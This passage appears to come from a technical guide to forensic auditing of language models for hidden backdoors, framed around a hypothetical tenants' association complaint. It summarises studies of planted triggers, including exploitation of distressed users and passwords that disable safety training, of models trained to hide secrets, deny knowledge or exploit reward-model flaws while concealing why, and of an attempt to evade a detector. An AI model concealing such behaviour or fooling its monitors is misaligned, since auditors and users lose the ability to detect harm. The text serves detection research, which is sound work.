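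The text from step 1 could be valuable by itself. If the contractor has deleted its training examples and the model, given only the opening marker, writes a letter from the association with a thirty-day deadline, that letter might be the best surviving trace of those examples. Models can also generate letters that weren't in their training data, so the examiner should compare the output with the association's files. A long word-for-word match with a letter that the association never published would be very hard to explain by chance.

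### Training a public model to imitate the suspect

A hidden condition may have no fixed wording for a model to memorize. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for such a condition by training a second model to imitate the suspect. The researchers start with a public model they assume is clean, the "anchor", and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on thousands of ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If those prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, the second model has no examples of it to learn from. The two models should then respond similarly to ordinary prompts but differently to prompts near the trigger.

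To measure the disagreement on a new prompt x, Haselhorst and colleagues compare the activations h at the last fragment of the prompt, before either model has begun to answer, and add up the differences over all layers:

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h(imitation, x), h(suspect, x))]

If a model had only two layers, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.97, the score would be 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. Haselhorst and colleagues calculate a second score that adds up the distances between the activations instead of the differences in direction.

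The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Each group had a theme, such as discussing education policy or sharing news of a parent's death. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any model had a backdoor, though the researchers specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour.

An auditor would probably read only the top of the list, so the most useful measure is a top-ten ranking score. To calculate it, the researchers divide the relevance of each group in the top ten by log₂(rank + 1), add up the results, and divide that total by the highest total possible. If only one group were relevant, the score would be 1 if that group ranked first, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth, and 0 if lower.

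| What sets off the behaviour | Top-ten score, using direction | Top-ten score, using distance | Score by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Openly racist remarks | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Disclosed emotional vulnerability | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Claimed federal affiliation together with a policy question | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Politically sensitive topics about China (Qwen2.5, as released) | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
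| Politically sensitive topics about China (DeepSeek 7B, as released) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The researchers planted the first four behaviours themselves. About 5% of the training examples for each behaviour contained the trigger, a much more realistic share than the half that Microsoft used. Roughly another 5% were prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with normal answers, which taught the model to show the behaviour only under the exact condition.

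As a check, Haselhorst and colleagues scored each suspect's list against the groups relevant to every other suspect. Nearly all of these mismatched top-ten scores were zero, so the high scores don't come from a few odd groups that stand out in every model.

### Two conditions that depend on the user

Two of the planted behaviours resemble the tenants' complaint because they depend on what users reveal about themselves.

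When a user disclosed acute distress, one model turned romantic and exploited that distress. Its highest-scoring groups of prompts included those disclosing a parent's recent death, a serious diagnosis in the family and a financial crisis. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could guess from this list that the model treats distressed users differently. The method also scored prompts that should trigger the behaviour much higher than near-misses, at an average of 7.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts compared with 0.9.

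Another model favored redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed an official federal position, such as a job at the Department of Justice, and asked for a view on policy. The method was less successful here, with a top-ten score of 0.32, still well above chance. Education policy, questions that assume particular political views, and users who said they were civil rights lawyers all ranked in the top 5% of groups. These groups suggest both halves of the condition, but the list doesn't show that both are required. Near-misses also scored 3.7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 7.0 for the full condition.

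An auditor could settle whether two halves of a condition belong together by testing prompts with both the federal position and the policy question, with each alone, and with neither. The tenants' examiner may need the same design, because the model might give a wrong deadline only when a prompt both mentions the association and asks about an eviction. The answers to prompts with only one of these might look harmless.

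Among the released models, the group on sensitive Chinese politics ranked first of 518 for Qwen2.5. Haselhorst and colleagues had trained an earlier version of Qwen to imitate the chat version. When they did the same with two versions of Llama 2, the China group scored below average, so the difference seems specific to Qwen's later training, although they do not claim that anyone intended it. For the DeepSeek model, the same group was in the top 5% but outside the top ten, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

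### How much the anchor matters

The method's best results come from tests in which the original model was available. For all four planted behaviours, the anchor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the researchers had fine-tuned to make the suspect.

They repeated two of the tests with an anchor from another family, Llama 3.1 8B. The top-ten score for emotional vulnerability fell from 0.62 to 0.10 with distance and to zero with direction. For racist remarks, the best score fell from 0.56 to 0.13. They did not repeat the test for federal affiliation, where the score was already lower.

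Prompts that met the full condition still scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, clearly higher than near-misses. An unrelated anchor may therefore be adequate for testing a suspected condition, though poor for discovering an unknown one. This suits the tenants' examiner, who can write prompts that mention the association and doesn't need to pick it out of a list of 518 groups.

A closer relative may be enough for a broader search. In tests on two Llama 2 models with secret passwords that switched off their safety training, the anchor shared only an early ancestor with them, and the top-ten scores were between 0.68 and 0.80. The method found the dangerous requests that the tampering affected, such as requests for help with explosives or cyberattacks, but could not find the passwords. Separately trained chat models tend to handle dangerous requests differently, which may account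 for some of the score.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter model, which quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans, with a penalty for departing from the anchor's activations on other prompts. With the strongest penalty, the "harry potter" group fell from 1st to 86th of 518. But the model then gave the planted response to only 13% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and to 2% of those that weren't. The researchers took this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the behaviour.

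That conclusion is less reassuring for the tenants, because the gap in their matched-pair test was only 9 points and even the weakened Harry Potter model had a gap of 11. An attacker who wanted to harm only some of the members could accept a weaker effect and stay well down the list.

The Harry Potter model is also a test of the memorization that Microsoft's scanner relies on. Haselhorst and colleagues let the model write freely 512 times, up to 30 fragments each time. Only one output, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. They didn't run the rest of the scanner, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two methods, but it suggests that a model leaks much less when few of its training examples contain the trigger and their wording varies. The researchers' distance score ranked the "Goblet of Fire"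 question second among the 512 outputs, so an examiner could use imitation to pick out the few revealing leaked outputs.

### Feeding the model its own answers

Microsoft's scanner and the imitation method both need the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a method that requires only sending messages and reading the replies. Hasan and Hossain start with an ordinary prompt such as "How do I make coffee?", send the model's answer back as the next message, and repeat this up to ten times. Each message begins a new conversation, so the model sees only its own last answer.

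The researchers planted backdoors in six models with between 3 and 15 billion weights. A request such as "steal customer data" made these models reply with the name of a type of attack. With 20 starting prompts per model, the loop worked for 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt and exposed five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one combination, whose prompt asked for help with lost credentials and so was already close to a trigger.

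The count of five may be too high. The loop also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2. One answer had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI, and the other had drifted into a science-fiction story about a surveillance system. The tampered version raised only one alarm, also for surveillance, after the starting prompt "What is AI?", so that apparent detection could be the same kind of mistake.

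Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, avoided both false alarms and saved 60% of the queries. They noticed this in results they already had, so it still needs to be confirmed on other models.

Hasan and Hossain explain that the loop works because each answer is fed back to the model as a user's message, so the model increasingly writes as if it were a user. In one loop that began with "What is Python?", the model offered help several times in a row, then asked for database credentials at step 8, and the backdoor responded at step 9. The main reason to doubt that the method would work as well elsewhere is that 80% of the training examples contained triggers, so a typical "user" in that training asked for something malicious. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1% to 3% and warn that the method could work much less well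 there.

The association could try the loop on the public assistant today, but a negative result would mean little. The examiner also has to recognize a bad answer. "Credentials stolen" is suspicious in almost any conversation, but "thirty days" is wrong only for a particular kind of appeal, and the loop may have moved to a different legal question by the time that answer appears.

### Choosing a search for the tenants

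The best method depends on what the examiner thinks the condition might be.

| Suspected condition | Where to start | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word or fixed string, such as the reference number on the association's letters | Microsoft's scanner, with eviction questions in the final test | The model may not have memorized enough examples that contain the string |
| A topic, such as rent strikes | Imitation, with groups of prompts on many topics | Legitimate training on the topic also raises the score |
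| A kind of person, such as an association member | Imitation, with groups of prompts from different kinds of users | None of the groups may come close to the real target |
| Any of these, without access to the weights | Matched pairs, with the output loop as a cheap extra | The loop may find nothing if triggers were rare in training |

If the base model turns up, the examiner can also look for a trigger word by ranking words according to their effect on the weight difference between the two models. None of these searches would find a trigger in a speaker's voice, like those Krčo and colleagues planted, so if members phone the assistant, the examiner also needs to test recordings.

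The association's saved conversations are also useful here, because close variations on members' real messages should be a much better place to start than random questions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a detector based on test prompts catches more backdoors when the prompts share more wording with the real trigger. The trigger in its main experiment cited a numbered internet standard, and citations of other standards revealed the backdoor just as well.

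Someone who knows the harm could in theory work backwards to the condition that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce the bad behaviour without the trigger, then checked which sparse autoencoder features that change resembled. The approach recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings, so the tenants' examiner shouldn't count on it.

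Imitation looks more promising for a condition such as membership, but the choice of training prompts matters. The contractor's job was to train the model on legal questions, so if the imitation learns only from general conversation, every question about evictions may score highly, whoever asks it. Haselhorst and colleagues had this problem with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Prompts about automated grading ranked first, but nearly all of that model's extra training had involved graded tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the score reflected the cheating or just the extra training. The tenants' examiner should therefore train the imitation on plenty of ordinary eviction questions, but none from members. If members' questions were included, the imitation could learn the difference the examiner is looking for.

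The examiner can then score eviction questions grouped by who asks them: members of the association, members of other associations, rent strikers, people who paste the template letter without mentioning the association, residents of each district, and landlords. Because every group asks about eviction, a high score for one group is more likely to reflect who is asking.

Model size could be an obstacle. The models in these trials had at most 15 billion weights, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested none above 9 billion. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* recounts an attempt at a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, which hid backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each. Entrants had the complete weights and could request activations. Even so, the writer's first attempt failed. It used an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts.

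The examiner still needs to run a matched-pair test on any group that stands out, because a high score shows that the model processes the group unusually, not that it gives wrong answers. In the Harry Potter model, for example, the signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. If residents of one district stand out and members from elsewhere do not, the examiner should write new pairs that vary the district but stay within an area where the same deadline applies. The association might then have to change its complaint, and people who never joined it could have the same claim.

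## Tracing the behaviour inside the model

The matched-pair test shows that mentioning the association changes the answer, and the swap test shows that the suspect model's weights are responsible. But the association's name could simply be an odd string that throws the model off, as an unusual spelling might. The association alleges something more specific, that the model works out who its members are and answers them differently. To support this, the examiner has to show that the model's internal representation of the user causes the worse answer. The argument has four steps:

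1. The model's activations represent the user as a member.
2. This representation is active in the conversations where members get the wrong deadline.
3. Removing it gives members the correct deadline about as often as other users.
4. Adding it for other users gives them the wrong deadline.

Steps 1 and 2 are correlations, while steps 3 and 4 require experiments on the running model. Each of the main tools has a typical error:

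| Tool | What the examiner gets | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | A probability that the user is a member | The score reflects wording that has no effect on the model's answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features, each with a proposed meaning | The meaning is wrong, or the feature does not affect the answer |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's activations) | A description in words | A confident wrong guess |
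| Activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) | The share of the difference between two answers that moves with the copy | The copy carries other information besides identity |
| Ablation (removing a representation) | The error rate without that representation | The removal damages the model |

The model's own written reasoning is a poor substitute for these tools. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that screen job applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

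### Reading who the user is

A probe turns activations into a probability:

P(member) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and the examiner fits w and c on prompts from known members and non-members. If every member's prompt contains the association's name, a program that searches for the name will also be right every time, so a perfect probe score proves very little. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes measuring a probe against two reference points:

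share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's floor is the score of a simple classifier that is given only the text, and its ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The age and gender probes for Llama-2-Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) scored about the same as the floor because the invented conversations were full of clues to those traits.

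Probes for whether a statement is true did much better in a harder test, in which researchers trained them on comparisons between numbers and tested them on translations from Spanish. A text classifier scored 0.49, which is chance, while the best probe scored 0.97. The probe therefore closed 94% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score, calculated as (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49).

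The tenants' examiner can copy this design by training a probe on prompts from members who name the association and testing it on prompts from members who paste the template letter without naming it. The two sets should share as little wording as possible. If the probe still works on the second set and the text classifier doesn't, the model probably connects both cues with the same group.

The examiner also needs to take the activations from realistic conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes probes that read a model's activations after a user's introduction and an added sentence, which begins "I think the" and names the trait in question. That sentence may prompt the model to infer a trait it would otherwise ignore, so for step 2 the examiner should run the probe on the members' saved conversations with nothing added.

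A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of members. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each h measures how active that feature is. To interpret a feature, people read the texts that activate it most strongly. A feature that is active for members of a tenants' association might therefore be labelled "tenants' association" even if it responds to apostrophes in the names of organizations.

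Activation oracles give their results in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained copies of a model on about a million examples that paired activations with questions and answers. To use an oracle, an examiner inserts the suspect model's activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and asks, for example, "What group does this user belong to?" One test, which resembles the tenants' case, used models that had learned to answer as though every user had the same gender and to deny knowing what it was. The oracle could often name the gender anyway, but the results for a simpler version depended heavily on the learning rate, a training setting. That version scored 91% with the best learning rate and only 65% with the second best.

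An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to name secret words that other models had learned to hide. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Giving the oracle a list of candidate words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them worked much better. When no list was available, the best measure was how often the same answer came up in twenty tries. The tenants' examiner can list several groups, including some that have nothing to do with housing, and check whether the oracle gives the suspected target a clearly higher probability than the others.

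The examiner should use an oracle trained on the public base model, because one trained on the suspect model's own activations can hide what the examiner is looking for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) compared oracles on models that gave hints about a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding that same word. Those oracles still contained information about the word but had learned not to report it. An expert relying on such an oracle could report in good faith that the suspect model had no concept of the association.

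### When the model knows but does not care

Reading membership from the activations completes step 1 at most. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. For example, the sign-off names in Van Koevering and Field's experiments left a trace in the activations but did not change the replies.

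Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that a model can represent groups of people well but hardly use that information in its predictions. The experiment asked the model Mistral-7B to predict how groups of Americans, such as young Democrats, would answer survey questions. Within one small component of the model, the groups were arranged much as they are in real surveys, with like-minded groups close together. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

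In the tenants' case, the gap in answers already shows that something about membership affects the model's responses. It is still unclear whether the representation the examiner found causes that gap.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, offer a way to test step 2 more closely. They gave five models pairs of conversations that were identical except for small cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asked for five movie recommendations. For each pair, they measured the relative size of the change in activations:

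s = |h(cued) − h(neutral)| / |h(question alone)|

In all five models, when cues suggested that the user was Black or a child, pairs with a larger s also tended to have a larger change in recommendations. The study's strongest correlation was 0.87, for cues that the user was Asian. Cues that the user was White did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlations were weak. The tenants' examiner can calculate s for each matched pair and check whether it rises with the probability of "thirty". Such a rise would still be only a correlation. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that their cues changed the topic as well as the user's apparent identity. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get different movie recommendations simply because they mentioned a holiday.

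### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, is the clearest demonstration that detection and control do not always go together. It examined Gaperon, a family of English and French models with backdoors designed to be harmless. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", in German. The backdoors work up to 99% of the time, and software can identify the language of the output.

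The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, then looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not elsewhere. They compared 5,000 prompts with a trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 samples of general text. The translation requests were an important control because a feature that was active both after the trigger and during an ordinary translation into French might have nothing to do with the backdoor.

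They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. A perfect score is 1. They then used 100 English prompts to test whether the features controlled the behaviour. First, they added a feature to prompts without a trigger and counted how many the model continued in the target language. Second, they removed the best candidates from triggered prompts and measured how much the rate of switching fell.

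The table gives the best results at a middle layer of the larger model. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream.

| Trigger | Where the features were | Best F1 | Prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in switching after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
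| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward part | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward part | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All six rows of the table have perfect or nearly perfect detectors, but only the residual stream offered any real control over the behaviour. The figures within a row can come from different autoencoders, so the table slightly overstates what a single autoencoder can do. But one autoencoder achieved nearly all of the French result. Removing its selected features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them produced French on 89% of clean prompts.

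A feature that is active for every member and no one else could therefore mislead the tenants' examiner in the same way as the weights that revealed Khilar's backdoor. If the examiner testifies that the feature causes the wrong deadlines, the company's expert could delete it and show that members still get the answer "thirty". The examiner should run this test before making any claim about cause.

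Removing features stopped the German trigger completely in the best cases, but adding them to clean prompts did nothing. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German for one feature to activate the trigger, since German made up less than 1% of their training text. So in step 4, removing the membership representation is a more important test than adding it. If adding it doesn't make other users' answers worse, that alone doesn't refute the association.

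Features can also reflect the outcome instead of causing it. In the last layer of the larger model, a standard estimate of influence ranked the top French feature among the 20 most important on 92% of prompts. Yet removing all three candidate features from that layer raised the rate of French from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it. Earlier layers had already determined that the output would be in French. A feature for "thirty days" in the tenants' model could likewise be active whenever the model is about to give that answer, whatever the reason.

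Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders without any triggered text, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. Some of the resulting features made the model respond to more than 90% of clean prompts in French or German. This shows only that the model can write in those languages, which it could do without a backdoor. The tenants' examiner could easily misread a similar result, because almost any model can be pushed into answering "thirty".

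The study covers fixed triggers and an obvious change in behaviour. Tracing would be harder if the model's error rate rose from 6% to 15% only for users who belong to a particular group. The autoencoders also did not train reliably on a model with 24 billion weights.

### Swapping activations between two users

Activation patching tests whether a representation affects the model's output by copying it from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to change it.

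For the tenants, the examiner would run a member's question and the matching question from a gardener, then copy activations from the gardener's run into the member's. The result is usually a fraction:

recovery = (patched − member) / (gardener − member)

Each term is the probability the model gives the correct deadline. If it is 0.30 for the member, 0.90 for the gardener and 0.75 after the swap, the recovery is 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. Recovery can be below 0% or above 100%, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because a swap can push the model the other way or overshoot.

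Two swaps always succeed, so they are uninformative. Replacing the activations for the association's name before the first layer is the same as editing the text, and replacing the last activation in the last layer copies the gardener's answer. The informative swaps are in between, for example at the end of the question in a middle layer. Repeating them across layers and positions maps where information about the user affects the deadline.

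A swap can also move the model's predictions in the wrong direction. Robbani took the component that mapped the groups well and copied its output from one group's prompt into another's. For groups defined by race and religion, the predictions moved away from the opinions of the group whose prompt supplied the output, and the swap did worse than a random one in all 12 pairs of groups. Copying all 32 components of that kind in the same layer had a clear effect in the intended direction for only one of six types of group. The examiner should therefore report every swap attempted, including those that failed.

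*From Approximation to Emergence* calls for four kinds of evidence together: swapping restores the behaviour, removing the mechanism destroys it, a simpler version of the mechanism preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

### Removing membership from the tenants' model

To remove the representation, the examiner first has to find its direction. A simple method is to subtract the gardeners' activations from the members' in one set of matched pairs, average the differences and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction v. The examiner then writes 400 new pairs and, while the model reads each member's question, replaces every activation h with:

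h′ = h − (v·h − b)v

Here v·h measures how strongly the activation points along v, and b is the average of v·h for gardeners. If v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (5, 5) and b = 2, then v·h is 7, which is 5 too high, and h′ is (5, 5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). The member's activation now matches the gardeners' average along v and is unchanged at right angles to v.

In the invented case, the results might be:

| Change to the suspect model | Members given the wrong deadline | Other users given the wrong deadline | Score on an unrelated legal exam |
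| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 6% | 80% |
| Members moved to the gardeners' level along v | 7% | 6% | 80% |
| Members moved the same distance in random directions | 15% | 6% | 80% |
| Members moved the same distance along a landlord direction | 14% | 6% | 79% |
| Other users moved to the members' level along v | 15% | 14% | 80% |

Removing membership lowers the members' wrong answers from 60 to 28 out of 400, an improvement of 8 percentage points. If 36 wrong answers became right and 4 right answers became wrong, the formula from the matched-pair test gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 11 points. The interval would be wider if many of the questions came from the same templates.

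The examiner should compare v with many random directions, because any disturbance might make a model change a shaky answer. The examiner should move the activations as far along each random direction as along v. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random direction typically captures only about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, of the activation vector's length, so deleting it would barely change anything and v would pass the comparison too easily. If v were no different from a random direction, the chance of it helping members more than each of 99 random directions would be about 1 in 100.

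When Yan and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with race from the model Qwen3-8B, the share of recommended movies that matched racial stereotypes fell by up to 12.8 points. Subtracting a random direction as a control changed the share by 0.1 points. These results came from the strongest version of their edit, which subtracted the component five times. This leaves −4 times the original amount, so it reverses the representation instead of removing it. The tenants' examiner should rely on the plain replacement and report stronger edits separately.

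**Another group's direction.** A direction for landlords is a stricter control than a random one because the model uses that part of its activations. If changing it helps members as much as changing v does, v may represent something broader, such as having a stake in a housing dispute. The examiner should also test the second tenants' association's direction. It will probably overlap with v, and subtracting the overlap shows whether the effect depends on the first association in particular. If the effect disappears, the model may be treating organized tenants in general worse.

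Published results suggest that such clean separation is possible but far from guaranteed. Yan and colleagues tried to remove one trait while leaving another intact in 18 settings. The targeted stereotypes fell significantly in seven, and the other trait stayed unchanged in only three of those. In Mistral-7B, removing gender lowered gender stereotypes by 16.9 points and changed racial ones by 0.4. In Qwen3-8B, removing either race or age could affect both. The Gaperon models also give reason to expect overlap, because about half the layers examined in the larger one had features that responded to both triggers.

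A stable exam score on unrelated tasks suggests that the edit left the rest of the model unchanged. The exam should include legal questions whose correct answer is "thirty days". An edit that merely stops the model from producing the word "thirty" would correct the wrong deadlines members receive but leave their cause in place, and the model would get these questions wrong.

Two further comparisons would strengthen the result. In the first, the examiner tests a prompt from someone who names the group but isn't a member, such as a journalist who writes "I'm reporting on the Eastside Tenants' Association." If the journalist also gets the wrong deadline, and the membership direction v is just as active, the model is responding to the name and not to membership. In the second, the examiner adds v in the base model. If that has no effect there but produces "thirty" in the suspect model, training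 after the public release connected the group with the wrong deadline.

Finally, the examiner should calculate v from members who name the association and test it on those who paste the template letter. Karvonen and Marks did something similar for hiring. They found directions for race and gender using invented scenarios that stated these traits or signalled them through names, then applied the directions to real résumés where only a college affiliation hinted at race. Bias fell to under 2.5 percentage points in every test. If a direction works for cues it was not built from, it is much more likely to represent the group than to represent a particular string.

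### Whether the edit broke the model

The company's expert will object that nobody runs the model with edited activations, so these tests prove nothing about how it behaves in ordinary use. The objection has some merit. Karvonen and Marks first tried to delete demographic directions by setting the component along them to zero. This worked for two models but left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The component may never be zero in ordinary use. Moving it to the midpoint between the two groups worked much better. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by 0.1 points for one model and 3.7 for the worst affected.

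Rebuilding a model's activations from an autoencoder's features loses some information. In the Gaperon study, this loss alone stopped the backdoor in two of the four autoencoders for French in the middle layer's residual stream, before anyone removed a feature. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a removal only if the model still switched languages at least half the time after rebuilding alone. An expert who skipped this check could delete any feature and wrongly conclude that deleting it had stopped the backdoor.

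General damage is unlikely to explain the tenants' results, though, because a broken model should make more mistakes or produce nonsense. In the table, members instead get the correct deadline more often, other users are unaffected and the exam score holds steady.

More seriously, the edit may produce the right result through a mechanism the model does not normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions, including swaps, push a model into states it would not normally reach. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate connections that play no part in ordinary answers. The finding challenges *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), which defends swapping on the grounds that activations copied from a real run keep the model within its normal range.

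In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well an examiner could tell when an intervention succeeds only by activating an abnormal pathway. They added hidden pathways to four models. These pathways did nothing on ordinary prompts, but an intervention could activate them, so the researchers knew which successes depended on them. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of how unusual the edited activations looked did worse than guessing. A better check was to rerun the edited model while holding later neurons within the ranges seen in ordinary runs that end in the same answer. If the edit no longer produces that answer, it probably relied on an abnormal pathway. This check separated genuine from false successes well, with an AUROC of at least 0.82, when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but it was unreliable when only the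 combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on such abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of intervention, in which the researchers barred an optimizer from the most obvious directions and then had it search for a way to flip the answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the more visible kind, 81% to 100% of the optimizers' successes ran mainly through them. The tenants' examiner therefore has good reason to use a plain average of differences rather than search for the edit that gives the most impressive result.

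A failed removal is also hard to interpret, because models can store the same information in several places. Robbani notes that changing one layer at a time may miss a copy in another. Before giving up, the tenants' examiner should at least try editing every layer and every position in the text, as Karvonen and Marks did. If members still get the wrong deadline, the examiner has failed to find the mechanism, but that doesn't weaken the evidence of a gap from the matched-pair test.

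## How often these methods are right, and what a clean result means

Suppose the company's own expert runs a backdoor scanner and an activation oracle on the suspect model and finds nothing. Whether this clears the model, as the company will claim, depends on each method's sensitivity (the share of altered models it catches) and false positive rate (the share of clean models it wrongly flags). American judges may also weigh a method's known error rate under the Daubert standard for expert evidence. Researchers can't measure these rates on disputed models, because nobody knows for certain which ones have been altered. Instead, they plant a behaviour in a model themselves and test whether others can find it.

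### A blind audit by four teams

The best-known trial of this kind is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It built on a common training method in which a second model, the reward model, scores a chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. Anthropic invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. One group of researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these mistakes through invented documents, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it never to admit why. The model then exploited some of the other five, which suggested that it was pursuing high scores in general rather than repeating 47 separate habits.

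Four other teams investigated the model without knowing how the first group had trained it. Only three of them could search a sample of its training data. After this open-ended investigation, Anthropic gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and for other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. A single researcher on the best-performing team found the documents about reward models in 90 minutes. That team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the sparse autoencoder features that they activated. Once a team had found the documents, it could read the list of mistakes in them or ask the model for everything on the subject.

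Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked equally well, so the autoencoder may have added little. The autoencoder was more useful when the starting point was a bad answer. When the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the data for the recipe would have turned up only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes, and switching those on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

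The tenants' examiner is in roughly the same position as these teams after the hint, knowing of one bad behaviour but not its cause. The teams' result is a good reason to obtain the contractor's training examples. It is much weaker evidence of how often the method succeeds, since three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%. Anthropic also cautions that a real model's problem may not come from one small set of documents.

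Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the public Llama 3.3 70B. The original model sometimes revealed something about reward models when prompted to write the user's messages (1.2% of samples) or to complete a description of "the assistant" (11.4%). These prompts almost never worked on the rebuilt model after the researchers trained it to resist questioning. They found one autoencoder feature that was active wherever the model exploited a mistake, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. They ran no new game with human teams, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognized the feature's importance.

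### Success rates on 56 altered models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour, training two on conversations that demonstrated it and two on invented documents that described it. To keep the models from confessing, they trained all four on answers that revealed nothing, and for one model of each pair they also penalized answers that gave the behaviour away.

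An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it had to list ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of them right.

| What the agent had besides chat | Access to activations | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
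| User messages that the model wrote itself, in many settings created by a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Openings of answers for the model to continue, written in bulk by a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by the automated auditor Petri | No | 30.9% |
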